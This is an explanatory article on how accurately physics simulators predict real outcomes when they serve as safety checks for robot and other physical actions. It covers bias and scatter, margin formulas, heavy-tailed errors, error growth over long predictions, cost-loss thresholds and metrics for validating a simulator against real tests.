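# How well physics simulators predict real outcomes when they are used as safety checks

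## What it means to use a simulator as a safety check

A physics simulator is a program that computes how a physical system will behave, using equations, patterns learned from data, or both. Engineers have long used simulators to design structures and forecast the weather. They can also use one as a safety check, or safety oracle, which is a procedure that assesses whether a particular action is safe. The result decides whether the action goes ahead, so the check's usefulness depends on how closely the simulation matches what then happens. Roboticists call the difference the reality gap.

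For example, a robot arm may have to carry an open glass of water across a table. Its plan is a list of positions and speeds. Before the motors move, a simulator runs the plan and computes how far the water surface will tilt relative to the glass. A rule lets the arm move only if the largest tilt is below a limit, say 5°. Otherwise, the plan goes back for changes.

Hynninen and Kyrki (2026), in *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, supply real numbers for almost exactly this case. Their arm carried a cylinder of water 80 mm across and had to brake suddenly without letting the surface tilt more than 5°. They ran two of the stops in simulation as well, and the largest simulated tilts were 4.8° and 4.4°. With real water 100 mm deep, the camera footage showed 5.3° and 5.0°. The two researchers were not using the simulation to approve or block anything,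 but a check with a 5° limit would have passed both stops, and one of them then went over. (Going over did not mean spilling: 5° was a test setting.)

The question is pressing because AI systems now propose physical actions faster than people can test them. In *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory, language models write protocols for laboratory robots. Each protocol must pass a simulated run before the real one, because trying unchecked protocols on the hardware is slow and expensive and can break it.

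### The parts of the check

Any check of this kind has five parts: the proposed action, the simulator, an estimate of the starting state, a rule that defines harm, and a decision. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (Johansson, Lindmark and colleagues, 2025) describes one such check. The proposed action is a handover, in which one robot arm picks up a box and passes it to another. The simulator is a physics engine that computes the forces in joints, motors and contacts. The researchers assume they know where everything starts, but not how heavy the box is or how well the grippers hold it, so they give each combination of mass and friction a probability. Harm means that the box slips or a motor reaches its torque limit. The researchers measure both on the same scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the point of failure.

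The check first simulates the whole handover once, using best-guess values for mass and friction. It then recomputes only the moments closest to failure, using a 48-by-48 grid of masses and frictions, and averages the scores at each moment, weighted by probability. If any average reaches 0.75, the check blocks the plan. On the first attempt, the average was 0.781 at one moment, just after the second arm had taken the weight of the box, so the plan was blocked. The researchers then replaced the wide ranges with narrow ones centred on a slightly lighter box with better grip, as if the robot had prodded the box first. The worst score fell to 0.367, and the same plan passed.

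A verdict depends as much on what the operator knows about the box as on the plan. It also depends on the harm rule. The score is an average, so a plan can pass even though the heaviest and most slippery boxes in the assumed range would fall. All the tests were simulated, so nobody knows how a score of 0.75 relates to how often real boxes are dropped.

The estimate of the starting state is easy to overlook because it does not come with the simulator. In an example from *One Prior, Two Dynamics* (2026), the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a tabletop scene from a photo taken by a robot's head camera. In a physics simulator using the rebuilt scene, the robot's hand lifted a salt shaker. A learned simulator (a neural network trained on data to predict what happens next) started from the photo itself and predicted that the shaker would stay on the table. The small tapered shaker had become a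 taller, plain cylinder in the rebuilt scene, so the grasp may have fitted only the cylinder. Nobody tried the grasp on the robot, so it is unknown which prediction was right.

A safety check also needs a plan for what happens when it rejects an action. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a standard design in which a monitor judges the proposed action, a fallback policy (a program that chooses the robot's actions) keeps the system safe, and an intervention rule switches to the fallback when needed. For the arm with the glass, the obvious fallback is to brake, but braking can also cause a spill. When Hynninen and Kyrki let the arm brake without a model of the water, the surface tilted by more than 25° in some runs. An approval can also become outdated. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a plan stays valid only as long as the rules, models and information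 behind the check do. For example, a person who was not in the simulation may reach across the table two seconds after the action is approved.

### False clearances and false alarms

A check can be wrong in two ways. A false clearance is a verdict of "safe" on a plan that causes harm, and a false alarm is a verdict of "unsafe" on a plan that would have been harmless. For the glass, a false clearance means water on the electronics, or a scald if the drink is hot, while a false alarm usually means a slower trip. An operator learns of a false clearance when the accident happens, but does not learn of a false alarm, because the blocked action never runs. To count false alarms, an operator has to carry out some blocked plans on purpose, under conditions where harm does not matter.

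The loss of the Sleipner A platform base was a false clearance that cost roughly $700 million in total. On 23 August 1991, its builders were lowering the concrete structure into a Norwegian fjord when a wall gave way and the whole base sank. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, describe the investigation that two of them carried out for the design firm. Design software had checked several thousand locations under several hundred load cases but had not marked the ends of these walls as critical. Under the design rules, the wall should have held until the water pressure reached a head of 120 metres, but it broke at about 65 metres. False alarms can also cause problems, because designers who respond by thickening the walls too much end up with a base that does not float.

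A single accuracy figure does not separate false clearances from false alarms. If only one plan in a hundred spills, a check that approves every plan is right 99% of the time but catches no spills. Abderezaei, Pasricha and colleagues (2024), in *Clutter-Aware Spill-Free Liquid Transport via Learned Dynamics*, trained a neural network on recorded movements of glasses and other containers to classify a planned movement as spill-free or not. It was right for 94% of the movements in the validation set. The results on a robot arm matter more. When the arm carried out plans the network had approved, 29 of 30 runs succeeded, and the remaining run, with a glass 70% full, was a false clearance. On a round-bottomed flask, which the training data did not include, the network got only 8 of 12 cases right. The researchers attribute this to caution, because the network's input describes the flask as a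 simple cone-like shape that fits inside it and so spills sooner. If they are right, the four errors were false alarms, though they do not break the errors down by kind.

### Verification, validation and the sources of error

Verifying a simulator means checking that the program solves its equations correctly, while validating it means checking that they are the right equations for the purpose. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) defines validation as establishing how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". Hynninen and Kyrki model the water as a pendulum. Even if verification shows that their program computes the pendulum's swing correctly, validation still has to show that water in this glass moves enough like a pendulum to support a decision at 5°.

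Sleipner had one failure of each kind. The first was in the computer analysis of the whole structure, which put the shear force at the ends of the walls far too low. Such an analysis divides the structure into small pieces, and the computed stresses balance the real loads only approximately. Engineers reduce the mismatch by using smaller pieces, according to NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation. The second failure was in the formula for the wall's strength, which came from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977. Even a perfect calculation with it would have predicted failure at 120 metres. Software testing cannot find that kind of error, and the project's formal quality assurance found neither. A University of Toronto model based on experiments on reinforced concrete gave 62 metres on its first run, close to the real 65, but that run came after the structure had sunk.

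Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, state flatly that there are no perfect simulators, and go through a long catalogue of causes. For a safety check, five sources of error cover the ground:

- Wrong starting state: the simulation begins with still water, while the real water is already sloshing.
- Wrong parameters: when Hynninen and Kyrki deliberately set the pendulum 50% too long, the real water tilted by 7.7° instead of 5.3°.
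- Structural error, meaning missing or wrong physics that no parameter setting removes: a pendulum can stand in for water in a cylinder at small tilts, but may not fit a coffee mug at all.
- Numerical approximation: the program advances in small time steps, and the error of each step adds up over a long task.
- Harms that the simulator does not represent at all: Hynninen and Kyrki's simulator contains a container and its liquid but no arm and no room, so none of its runs can end with the arm hitting someone.

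Measurement reduces errors in the starting state and the parameters, and a faster computer reduces numerical error. Errors in the physics model and missing harms are harder to address, partly because varying the inputs does not reveal them. Johansson and colleagues recomputed the riskiest moments for 2,304 combinations of mass and friction, but if the physics engine models rubber's grip on cardboard incorrectly, the error is present in all 2,304. A missing harm is worse still, because the simulation can match reality in every quantity it computes and the check can still clear a harmful action. This is why *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) requires a model that covers every effect relevant to safety.

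### Bias and scatter

Error can have two parts, whatever its source. Bias is the part that has the same direction across many cases, and scatter is the variation around it from case to case. Suppose two simulators each predict the tilt of the water for the same five plans, and the arm then carries out all five. The invented figures below are real tilt minus simulated tilt, in degrees.

| Plan | Simulator A | Simulator B |
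|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 2 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 4 | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| 5 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Bias (mean) | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Scatter (standard deviation) | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A and B both typically miss by about 0.6°, but A is much more useful because its misses can be corrected. Adding 0.6° to each of A's predictions leaves a largest miss of 0.3° on these five plans. No fixed correction helps with B, so the only protection is a margin, the distance that the simulated result must keep from the limit before the check approves the plan.

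Hynninen and Kyrki's two comparisons gave differences of +0.5° and +0.6°. These suggest a consistent bias, but two cases are too few to establish one, and a bias can change with conditions. With water only 30 mm deep, the real tilts rose to 5.9° and 6.2°, and the researchers suspect their model underestimates sloshing in shallow water. If so, a correction based on deep water would be too small.

### Three uses that demand different accuracy

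People use simulators to rank options, estimate a failure rate, or approve a single action as safe. A simulator that is good enough for one of these uses can be useless for another.

Ranking plans requires the least accuracy from a simulator. If it underestimates every tilt by 0.6°, it still correctly identifies which of two plans produces less tilt. Hynninen and Kyrki's simulation correctly predicted more tilt in the first stop than in the second (4.8° against 4.4° in simulation, 5.3° against 5.0° in reality), even though a 5° check based on it would have wrongly cleared the first. Ranking goes wrong when the scatter is larger than the gap between the options, or when the simulated conditions do not match the real ones. At a depth of 60 mm, the real order of the two stops was reversed.

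Estimating a failure rate requires more accuracy, because bias no longer cancels. If the simulator underestimates every tilt, the estimated number of spills will be too low. Scatter matters less, since errors on individual plans can offset one another. For example, if 10 of 100 plans really spill and the simulator predicts 10 spills, the estimated rate is exactly right even if only 4 of the plans are the same. Used to check each plan, however, that simulator would produce 6 false clearances and 6 false alarms. Aljalbout and colleagues draw a related distinction between the reality gap and the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a policy does in simulation and in reality. The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. A good match between simulated and real success rates is therefore weak evidence that the simulator can judge a particular plan.

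When a simulator is used to clear a single action, its errors can't average out over many actions. The error on that action must be smaller than the distance between the simulated result and the limit. A simulator that may be off by 1° is accurate enough to clear a plan with a simulated tilt of 2°, but not a plan with a simulated tilt of 4.8°, which is too close to the limit.

NASA similarly grades simulations by how bad the consequences of a wrong decision would be and how much the decision depends on the simulation. Where there are ample tests of the real system, NASA considers the simulation's influence negligible, and managers may choose how much of the standard to apply even when lives are at stake. Where the simulation is the only information available, its influence is "controlling", and the whole standard should apply if a wrong decision could cause even a minor injury. A robot's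 simulated check of a plan is in this second class if the plan is unlike anything the robot has done before and there is no second model to consult.

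## Working out how much error a safety verdict can tolerate

Before looking at any simulator, a builder has to decide what counts as harm and how large a chance of it is acceptable. The builder can then use simple arithmetic to find the margin required for a given bias and scatter in the simulator's predictions. Sometimes no plan could meet that margin, and learning this early saves the work of building the check.

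### The margin formula

Suppose harm occurs when a real quantity, such as the tilt of the water, exceeds a limit. Let b be the bias and s the standard deviation of the error (real minus simulated). The check clears a plan if the simulated value is at least a margin m below the limit. For a plan exactly at that edge, harm occurs when the error is larger than m. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance of harm is at most p when

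m ≥ b + z·s

where z is the normal quantile for 1 − p, meaning the number of standard deviations above the mean that a normal variable exceeds with probability p. It is 3.09 for one in a thousand and 4.75 for one in a million.

Take a bias of 0.5° and a standard deviation of 1°. To keep the chance of harm below one in a thousand, the margin must be 0.5 + 3.09, or about 3.6°. With a 5° limit, the check could then clear only plans with a simulated tilt of 1.4° or less. For one in a million, the margin is 5.3°, which is more than the limit itself, so the check could not clear anything. (A real simulator may err less on gentle motions. The b and s in the formula should describe plans near the edge of clearance.)

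Each degree of bias adds one degree to the margin, and each degree of scatter adds three to five. At a tolerated risk of one in a thousand, simulator A from the earlier table therefore needs a margin of 1.2° and simulator B needs 2.5°.

The chance of harm is p only for a plan that just passes the check. In the first example, a plan with a simulated tilt one degree lower has a chance of harm of about 1 in 50,000. The average risk of cleared plans is therefore lower than p, but how much lower depends on how close they are to the limit. A planner that searches for the fastest permitted motion will choose plans closer to the limit, and will also tend to choose plans whose tilt the simulator underestimates. The formula does not account for that second effect, or for uncertainty in b and s, which have to be estimated from paired tests (the same case run in the simulator and in reality). A handful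 of tests is too few to estimate either value precisely.

### Heavy tails

When p is small, the result depends heavily on the assumption that errors are normally distributed. A simulator may be nearly right in most cases and completely wrong in a few, for instance when the simulated glass just misses an obstacle that the real one hits. Such errors are called heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are much more common than under a normal distribution.

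Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is a common model for heavy-tailed errors. When it is scaled to have the same standard deviation as before, its one-in-a-thousand point lies 5.9 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.09, so the margin rises from 3.6 to 6.4. The table gives the margins for a bias of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Shape of the errors | Margin for 1 in 1,000 | Margin for 1 in a million |
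|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 6.4 | 60 |
| Worst possible shape | 32 | 1,000 |

The last row comes from Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution, the chance that an error exceeds its mean by at least k standard deviations is at most 1/(1 + k²). A builder who knows only b and s cannot guarantee a tighter bound.

Ordinary testing will not easily show which row applies, because about 95% of normal errors and about 96% of these t-distributed errors fall within two standard deviations of the mean. But a builder who sets the margin at 5.3, expecting one accident in a million at the edge, would get about one in 500 if the errors were t-distributed. A claim of one in a million therefore depends mostly on errors that nobody has seen, so it needs support from something other than the fitted curve, such as a speed limit that caps how far the water can slosh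 whatever the simulator predicts.

### Residual risk after a yes-or-no verdict

Some checks return only "safe" or "unsafe", with no distance from a limit. The builder can then work from three rates: the share of proposed plans that are unsafe (u), the share of unsafe plans that the check blocks, called the detection rate (d), and the share of safe plans that it clears (c). Bayes' rule gives the share of cleared plans that are harmful:

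u(1 − d) / [u(1 − d) + (1 − u)c]

Suppose 1% of plans are unsafe, and the check is right for 90% of the unsafe plans and 90% of the safe ones. Out of 100,000 plans, 1,000 are unsafe, and the check blocks 900 of them and clears 100. Of the 99,000 safe plans, it blocks 9,900 and clears 89,100.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 100 | 89,100 | 0.11% |
| Blocked | 900 | 9,900 | 8.3% |

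The check has reduced the risk about ninefold, from 1% to 0.11%, but a robot that carries out 1,000 cleared plans a day would still cause about one accident a day. Of every 12 plans the check blocks, 11 would have been harmless.

To bring the residual risk down to one in a million, the detection rate would have to rise from 90% to about 99.991%, so that the check missed only 9 of every 100,000 unsafe plans. Reducing false alarms hardly helps, since the residual risk would still be 0.10% with none at all. Safer proposals help a great deal. If only one proposed plan in 100,000 were unsafe, the original 90% check would leave a risk of about one in a million. If a change of surroundings made 10% of plans unsafe, the same check would leave a risk of 1.2%. The residual risk therefore depends on both the check and the source of plans, so a builder who replaces the planner has to calculate it again.

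How much extra checks raise the detection rate depends on how often they miss the same unsafe plans. If their misses were independent, four checks that each catch 90% of unsafe plans would together catch 99.99%. Four simulators that share the same wrong friction model would tend to miss the same plans, so their combined detection rate would probably be lower.

In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out that an automated vehicle can pass tests covering every listed type of scenario without anyone knowing its chance of crashing in the next one. They also separate sampling error, which depends on which cases happen to be in the test and shrinks with more runs, from a simulator's bias, which only a better simulator can reduce. In their invented example, 17 of 500 road scenarios end in a near miss (3.4%),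 against 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The requirement is 95% confidence that the two rates agree to within 2 percentage points, but the data give only 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, partly because the new runs happen to contain more near misses.

A tolerance of two percentage points is loose for a rate of about 3% and useless for a rate of one in a million. The test also treats a simulator that predicts too many near misses the same as one that predicts too few. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that predicting too many may be tolerable, while predicting too few can be catastrophic.

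### How error grows with the length of the prediction

So far b and s have been fixed numbers, but both usually grow with the horizon, which is how far ahead the simulator predicts. A simulator starts each time step from its own previous output, so an early error feeds into everything after it. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) includes a short proof of how bad this can get. Suppose each step adds an error of at most ε, and any existing error grows by a factor of at most L per step. Then the error after K steps is at most

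ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴷ⁻¹)

If each of 50 steps adds an error of 0.01°, the total error is at most 0.1° when L is 0.9, 0.5° when L is 1, and 11.6° when L is 1.1. Whether the system damps or amplifies small differences can therefore matter more than the accuracy of a single step. Water settling in a glass damps them, while a stack of boxes about to topple amplifies them. *SmallWorlds* (2025), a set of tests for learned simulators, has an example of each. The error of a simulator called MoSim was fairly low at first but grew exponentially as the prediction got longer. On a task with a spinning object, errors decreased over time, probably because the object came to rest.

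A policy that reacts to what it observes can amplify simulation errors further, because a wrong simulated state leads to a wrong simulated action. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives an error bound for this case, but it holds only if the system and the policy together do not amplify errors too strongly.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until they are as large as the system's normal variation, so measuring the starting state more accurately keeps predictions useful for only a little longer. If errors double at a constant rate, a starting error ten times smaller takes only 3.3 more doubling times to reach the same size. For weather, the gain may be smaller still. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. At that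 rate, a tenfold reduction in starting error would add about 17 days. But the paper also cites a 2019 estimate that a tenfold reduction would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days in total.

Very small errors grow faster than larger ones, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect in the strict sense. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that learned weather simulators lack this effect. They ran ensembles, sets of simulations from slightly different starting states, and measured how quickly the members drifted apart. When the initial differences were larger, learned and equation-based simulators behaved alike. When they were tiny, the differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in the equation-based ensembles, but much more slowly in the learned ones.

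The spread of an ensemble can therefore underestimate s even when the forecasts are excellent. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both the accuracy and the missing error growth to training data that leave out small, fast processes. In one comparison, they used versions of the learned simulator Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version had much more realistic error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

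Reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards, has its own bound for systems with random outcomes, where the simulator gives a probability for each possible next state. The bound, known as the simulation lemma, comes from *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which proved that a policy's simulated and real average rewards will be close if the one-step errors are small enough. In that version, the permitted one-step error shrinks with the square of the horizon, so doubling the horizon cuts it to a quarter.

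Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give a form that is easier to apply. Score each step between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step on which the robot is touching a person. Add up the absolute differences between the real and simulated probabilities of the next state, and call the largest possible total ε. Over H steps, the expected total score can then be wrong by at most

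ε·H(H − 1)/4

The square appears because an error can occur at any of the H steps and can affect every step that remains. If ε is 0.002, meaning that the simulator puts 0.1% of the probability on the wrong next states, the bound is 0.045 harmful steps for a 10-step plan and about 5 for a 100-step plan. Errors in the scoring rule add up only in proportion to the horizon, as *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) also finds for a type of learned simulator. Over a long plan, a small error in the physics can therefore affect the verdict more than a small error in the definition of harm.

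A safety check often has to predict only whether harm will happen at all, and the possible error in that prediction grows more slowly. Lobel and Parr prove that after t steps the real and simulated distributions still share at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ of their probability. If harm is permanent, its predicted chance can therefore be wrong by at most 1 − (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. With the same ε, this limit is about 1% after 10 steps, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. Guaranteeing an error below one in a million over 100 steps would require a simulator that misplaces no more than one part in 100 million of the probability at each step.

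Nobody is likely to demonstrate that accuracy for a robot. But the bound is not overly pessimistic, because Lobel and Parr construct a case in which the error reaches it. In safety terms, their case pairs a simulator in which the system always stays safe with a reality in which every step carries a small chance of permanent failure.

The practical response is to predict less far ahead. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that researchers who train policies inside learned simulators sometimes keep each simulated run below ten steps because of the quadratic growth. Correcting the prediction with fresh observations also helps, though *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that no known method eliminates the problem. In the example with L equal to 1.1, checking 10 steps at a time instead of 50 cuts the largest possible error from 11.6° to 0.16°,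 if the robot measures its state exactly before each check. Shorter checks work only if the robot can still stop safely whenever a later check fails, which an arm holding a glass can usually do but an arm halfway through a throw can't.

### Choosing the acceptable chance of harm

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for choosing p, called the cost-loss rule. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, derives it in a few lines. Protection costs C whether or not the bad weather arrives. Without protection, the user loses L if it does arrive, so when its probability is q, the expected loss is qL. Protecting is cheaper when qL is greater than C, or

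q > C/L

Richardson traces the underlying model to Ångström's work in 1922. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits the threshold to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier.

For a safety check, protecting means blocking the plan. If a spill is 1,000 times as bad as a blocked plan, the check should block any plan with more than a one in a thousand chance of a spill, and one in a thousand is the p to use in the margin formula. Richardson lists cost-loss ratios from real decisions: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. A threshold of one in a million implies that the harm is a million times as bad as a blocked plan, which may be reasonable for a death but is hard to justify for a wet table.

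The rule also shows when a yes-or-no check is worth having. In the worked case, 0.11% of cleared plans and 8.3% of blocked plans were unsafe, so the check saves money only if harm costs between 12 and about 890 times as much as a blocked plan. Below that range, it is cheaper to run every plan. Above it, even cleared plans are too risky, and it is cheaper to block every plan. Richardson found the same pattern in five-day rain forecasts. A single yes-or-no forecast did not benefit users whose ratio of precaution cost to potential loss (C/L) was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from an ensemble helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose a threshold. Safety decisions tend to have a very low C/L, so a builder should ask for a probability or a distance from the limit wherever the simulator can supply one.

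However, the probabilities have to be right on average. If a simulator reports half the true probability of harm, a user who follows the rule will block a plan only when its true probability is above twice the correct threshold. Underestimates can lead to larger losses than overestimates. Suppose the correct threshold is one in a thousand. A tenfold overestimate leads the user to block some plans unnecessarily, wasting less than C on each. A tenfold underestimate lets through plans with a true chance of harm of up to 1%, and the expected loss from each can be up to 9C more than the loss from blocking it.

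A modest bias in the simulated quantity can cause errors of this size. If the standard deviation is 1 and a builder sets the margin for a risk of one in a thousand but overlooks a bias of 0.5, the real risk at the edge is nearly five in a thousand. If the margin is set for one in a million, the same oversight raises the risk about tenfold. Richardson's remedy is to relabel the probabilities, so that a 10% forecast of harm is treated as 20% if harm follows 20% of such forecasts. That requires a long record of forecasts and outcomes, which weather services have but most builders of safety checks don't.

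The basic rule also assumes that money can measure every consequence and that the user cares only about the long-run average. Both assumptions may fail when one accident could kill someone or close the company. Carter describes a more cautious version for operators with little capital, who could not survive a run of losses. They use a confidence limit for the forecast probability instead of the best estimate, to allow for its uncertainty, and so take precautions more often. In Carter's test on rain forecasts for Boston, the cautious version cost more than the basic rule at most cost-loss ratios.

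## Measuring a simulator's error against real outcomes

The margin formula uses a bias and a scatter, and the calculation for yes-or-no checks uses a detection rate. To estimate all three with paired tests, a builder chooses cases that represent the intended use, runs each one in the simulator and in reality, and compares the results. The comparison measure has to match the verdict, because a simulator that understates every risk can still get a perfect score on some popular measures.

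### Choosing and running the cases

Ideally, each kind of case is as common in the test as it will be in use. Random sampling achieves this, but most of the tests are then easy cases, so a builder may test hard cases more often and correct for it afterwards. Suppose nearly full glasses make up 5% of the plans that a check clears. The builder carries out 100 cleared plans with nearly full glasses, and 4 spill. Another 100 with emptier glasses produce no spills. The raw failure rate is 4 in 200, or 2%. Zhao and colleagues correct for this kind of sampling in road scenarios by weighting each group's failure rate by how common the group is in use. Here that gives 0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0% = 0.2%, a tenth of the raw rate.

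The test cases also have to be ones the builder didn't use to tune the simulator. If the builder adjusted the simulator's friction until it matched 20 recorded movements, a good match on those 20 shows only that the adjustment worked.

Real results vary even when the measured starting state is the same. If repeats of one real movement give tilts with a standard deviation of 0.3°, a simulator that predicts a single value cannot have a scatter in its errors much below 0.3°. Repeating a few real cases therefore shows how much of the scatter a better simulator could remove.

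### Error in the predicted quantity

For a check with a limit on tilt, the most useful record is the largest real tilt minus the largest simulated tilt in each pair. The mean of these differences is the bias b, and their standard deviation is the scatter s. If the errors are normally distributed, the standard error of s is about 10% of s with 50 pairs and about 35% with five.

Roboticists often measure the error in the robot's path instead. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, took commands recorded on real robot arms and replayed them in a simulator. The replay was open-loop, meaning that no policy reacted to what happened. The trajectory replay error is the average distance between the real and simulated positions of the robot's hand over T time steps:

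replay error = (1/T) Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖

where xᵢ is the real position at step i and xᵢ′ the simulated one. A similar formula covers the hand's orientation. Li and colleagues used the two errors to tune the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm. *Assessing the Reality Gap* describes replay error as a cheap diagnostic for cases where running the policy on the real robot is not feasible.

The average hides short, large errors. Over 100 steps, an average of 1 mm could mean 1 mm at every step, or 10 mm at ten steps and none at the rest. In the second case, the real hand could hit an obstacle that the simulated hand cleared by 5 mm. The measure also covers the hand but not the water. An open-loop replay cannot show whether a policy's reactions would correct an error or amplify it.

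### Difference in success rate

When researchers evaluate policies instead of single plans, they usually compare success rates. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests policies for a surgical robot in a learned simulator, reports the mean bias error:

MBE = (1/N) Σ (Sᵢ − Rᵢ)

where Sᵢ and Rᵢ are the simulated and real success rates in the i-th of N comparisons. (The sign is the reverse of b, which is real minus simulated.) Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a simulator that is 10 percentage points too optimistic about one policy and 10 points too pessimistic about another has a mean bias error of zero.

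Success is also different from safety, since an arm can deliver the glass but hit someone's hand on the way, and a failed grasp may harm nobody. For a safety check, R and S should therefore be rates of harm, as they are in the examples below that concern safety.

### Correlation and ranking

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the simulated and real rates follow a straight line:

r = Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)(Rᵢ − R̄) / √[Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)² · Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)²]

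where S̄ and R̄ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means a perfect upward line. But the line can have any slope and any starting point, as these invented harm rates for five policies show.

| Policy | Real harm rate | Simulated harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 6% | 3% |
| 4 | 8% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 5% |

The correlation is 1, although every simulated rate is half the real one. An operator who accepts policies with a simulated harm rate of up to 5% would accept all five, although the real rates of three are above that limit. The correlation would still be 1 if the simulated rates were a hundredth of the real ones.

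Li and colleagues point out two other weaknesses of Pearson correlation. It is lower when the relationship between simulated and real results is curved, even if the simulator ranks every policy correctly. It is also unstable when the policies perform about equally well, because small random differences in the real tests can then change r drastically.

Spearman's rank correlation avoids the problem with curves by comparing only the order. If dᵢ is the difference between a policy's simulated and real rank, and there are no ties, then

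ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [N(N² − 1)]

This number means little when there are few policies. Four policies can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking gets a perfect score about 4% of the time. Swapping two adjacent policies in a perfect ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn from human demonstrations, has only four methods per task, so it pools 16 method–task pairs. But if some tasks are hard and others easy both in simulation and in reality, the pooled correlation can be high even when the simulator ranks the methods within each task no better than chance.

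Rank correlation also treats all swaps of neighbours alike, however different the policies are. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order, the violation Vᵢⱼ is the difference between their real rates, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|. For pairs in the right order, it is zero. The measure takes the worst violation for each policy and averages these over all N policies:

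MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ Vᵢⱼ

Suppose three policies really succeed 90%, 85% and 50% of the time. If the simulator swaps the top two, the MMRV is (0.05 + 0.05 + 0)/3, or about 0.03. If it swaps the bottom two, the MMRV is (0 + 0.35 + 0.35)/3, or about 0.23. Spearman's ρ is 0.5 in both cases.

MMRV works well for success rates, but it can be misleading for rare harms. If one policy causes harm in 1% of runs and another in 0.1%, a simulator that ranks the more dangerous one as safer has an MMRV of only 0.009. For the five policies in the table, a simulator that predicted no harm would have an MMRV of 0.04, which also looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1.

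In *POLARIS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues compared 600 real runs with over 93,000 simulated ones and took high r and low MMRV together as the mark of "a well-calibrated simulation". The simulator in the table has the best possible value of both, yet it is not well calibrated. Li and colleagues are more careful, and say they aim to reproduce the relative performance of policies to guide research, not to replace real tests.

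A correlation between policy averages is also weak evidence that a simulator can predict individual runs. In one experiment in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), the correlation between paired real and simulated trials was about −0.05. A simulator with near-zero correlation between paired trials is useless for approving single plans, even if it ranks policies well.

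### The two-by-two table

The most direct way to measure the error of a check that clears or blocks individual plans is to count how often each verdict matches the real outcome. Suppose a builder runs 1,000 proposed plans through the check and then carries out all of them, including the blocked ones, using cold water and no electronics.

| | Spilled | Did not spill |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 4 | 930 |
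| Blocked | 16 | 50 |

Dividing the 4 false clearances by the 934 cleared plans gives 0.43%, the risk that a cleared plan spills. Dividing them by the 20 plans that spilled gives 20%, a rate almost 50 times as high. The check's detection rate is therefore 80%. A "false clearance rate" is ambiguous without its denominator. Below, the term means the share of cleared plans that cause harm.

The rates estimated from these counts are also imprecise. With 95% confidence, the share of cleared plans that spill could be as high as 1%, and the detection rate could be as low as 60%, because only 20 plans spilled.

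The table does not distinguish a tilt just over the limit from a full glass tipping over, so a builder should keep the measured tilts as well as the verdicts. With both the real and simulated tilts, the builder can recalculate the table for a different margin without running new experiments.

### Risk estimation fidelity

Zhao and colleagues propose a formal test of whether a simulator gives the right failure rate, which they call risk estimation fidelity. Let θʳ and θˢ be the true probabilities of failure per scenario on the road and in the simulator, and let a hat mark an estimate from a finite number of tests. The simulator passes for a tolerance ε and a confidence level 1 − α if

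Pr(|θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ| < ε) > 1 − α

The difference between the two estimates has three parts:

θ̂ˢ − θ̂ʳ = (θ̂ˢ − θˢ) + (θˢ − θʳ) + (θʳ − θ̂ʳ)

The outer terms are the sampling errors of the simulated and real tests, and the middle term is the simulator's bias.

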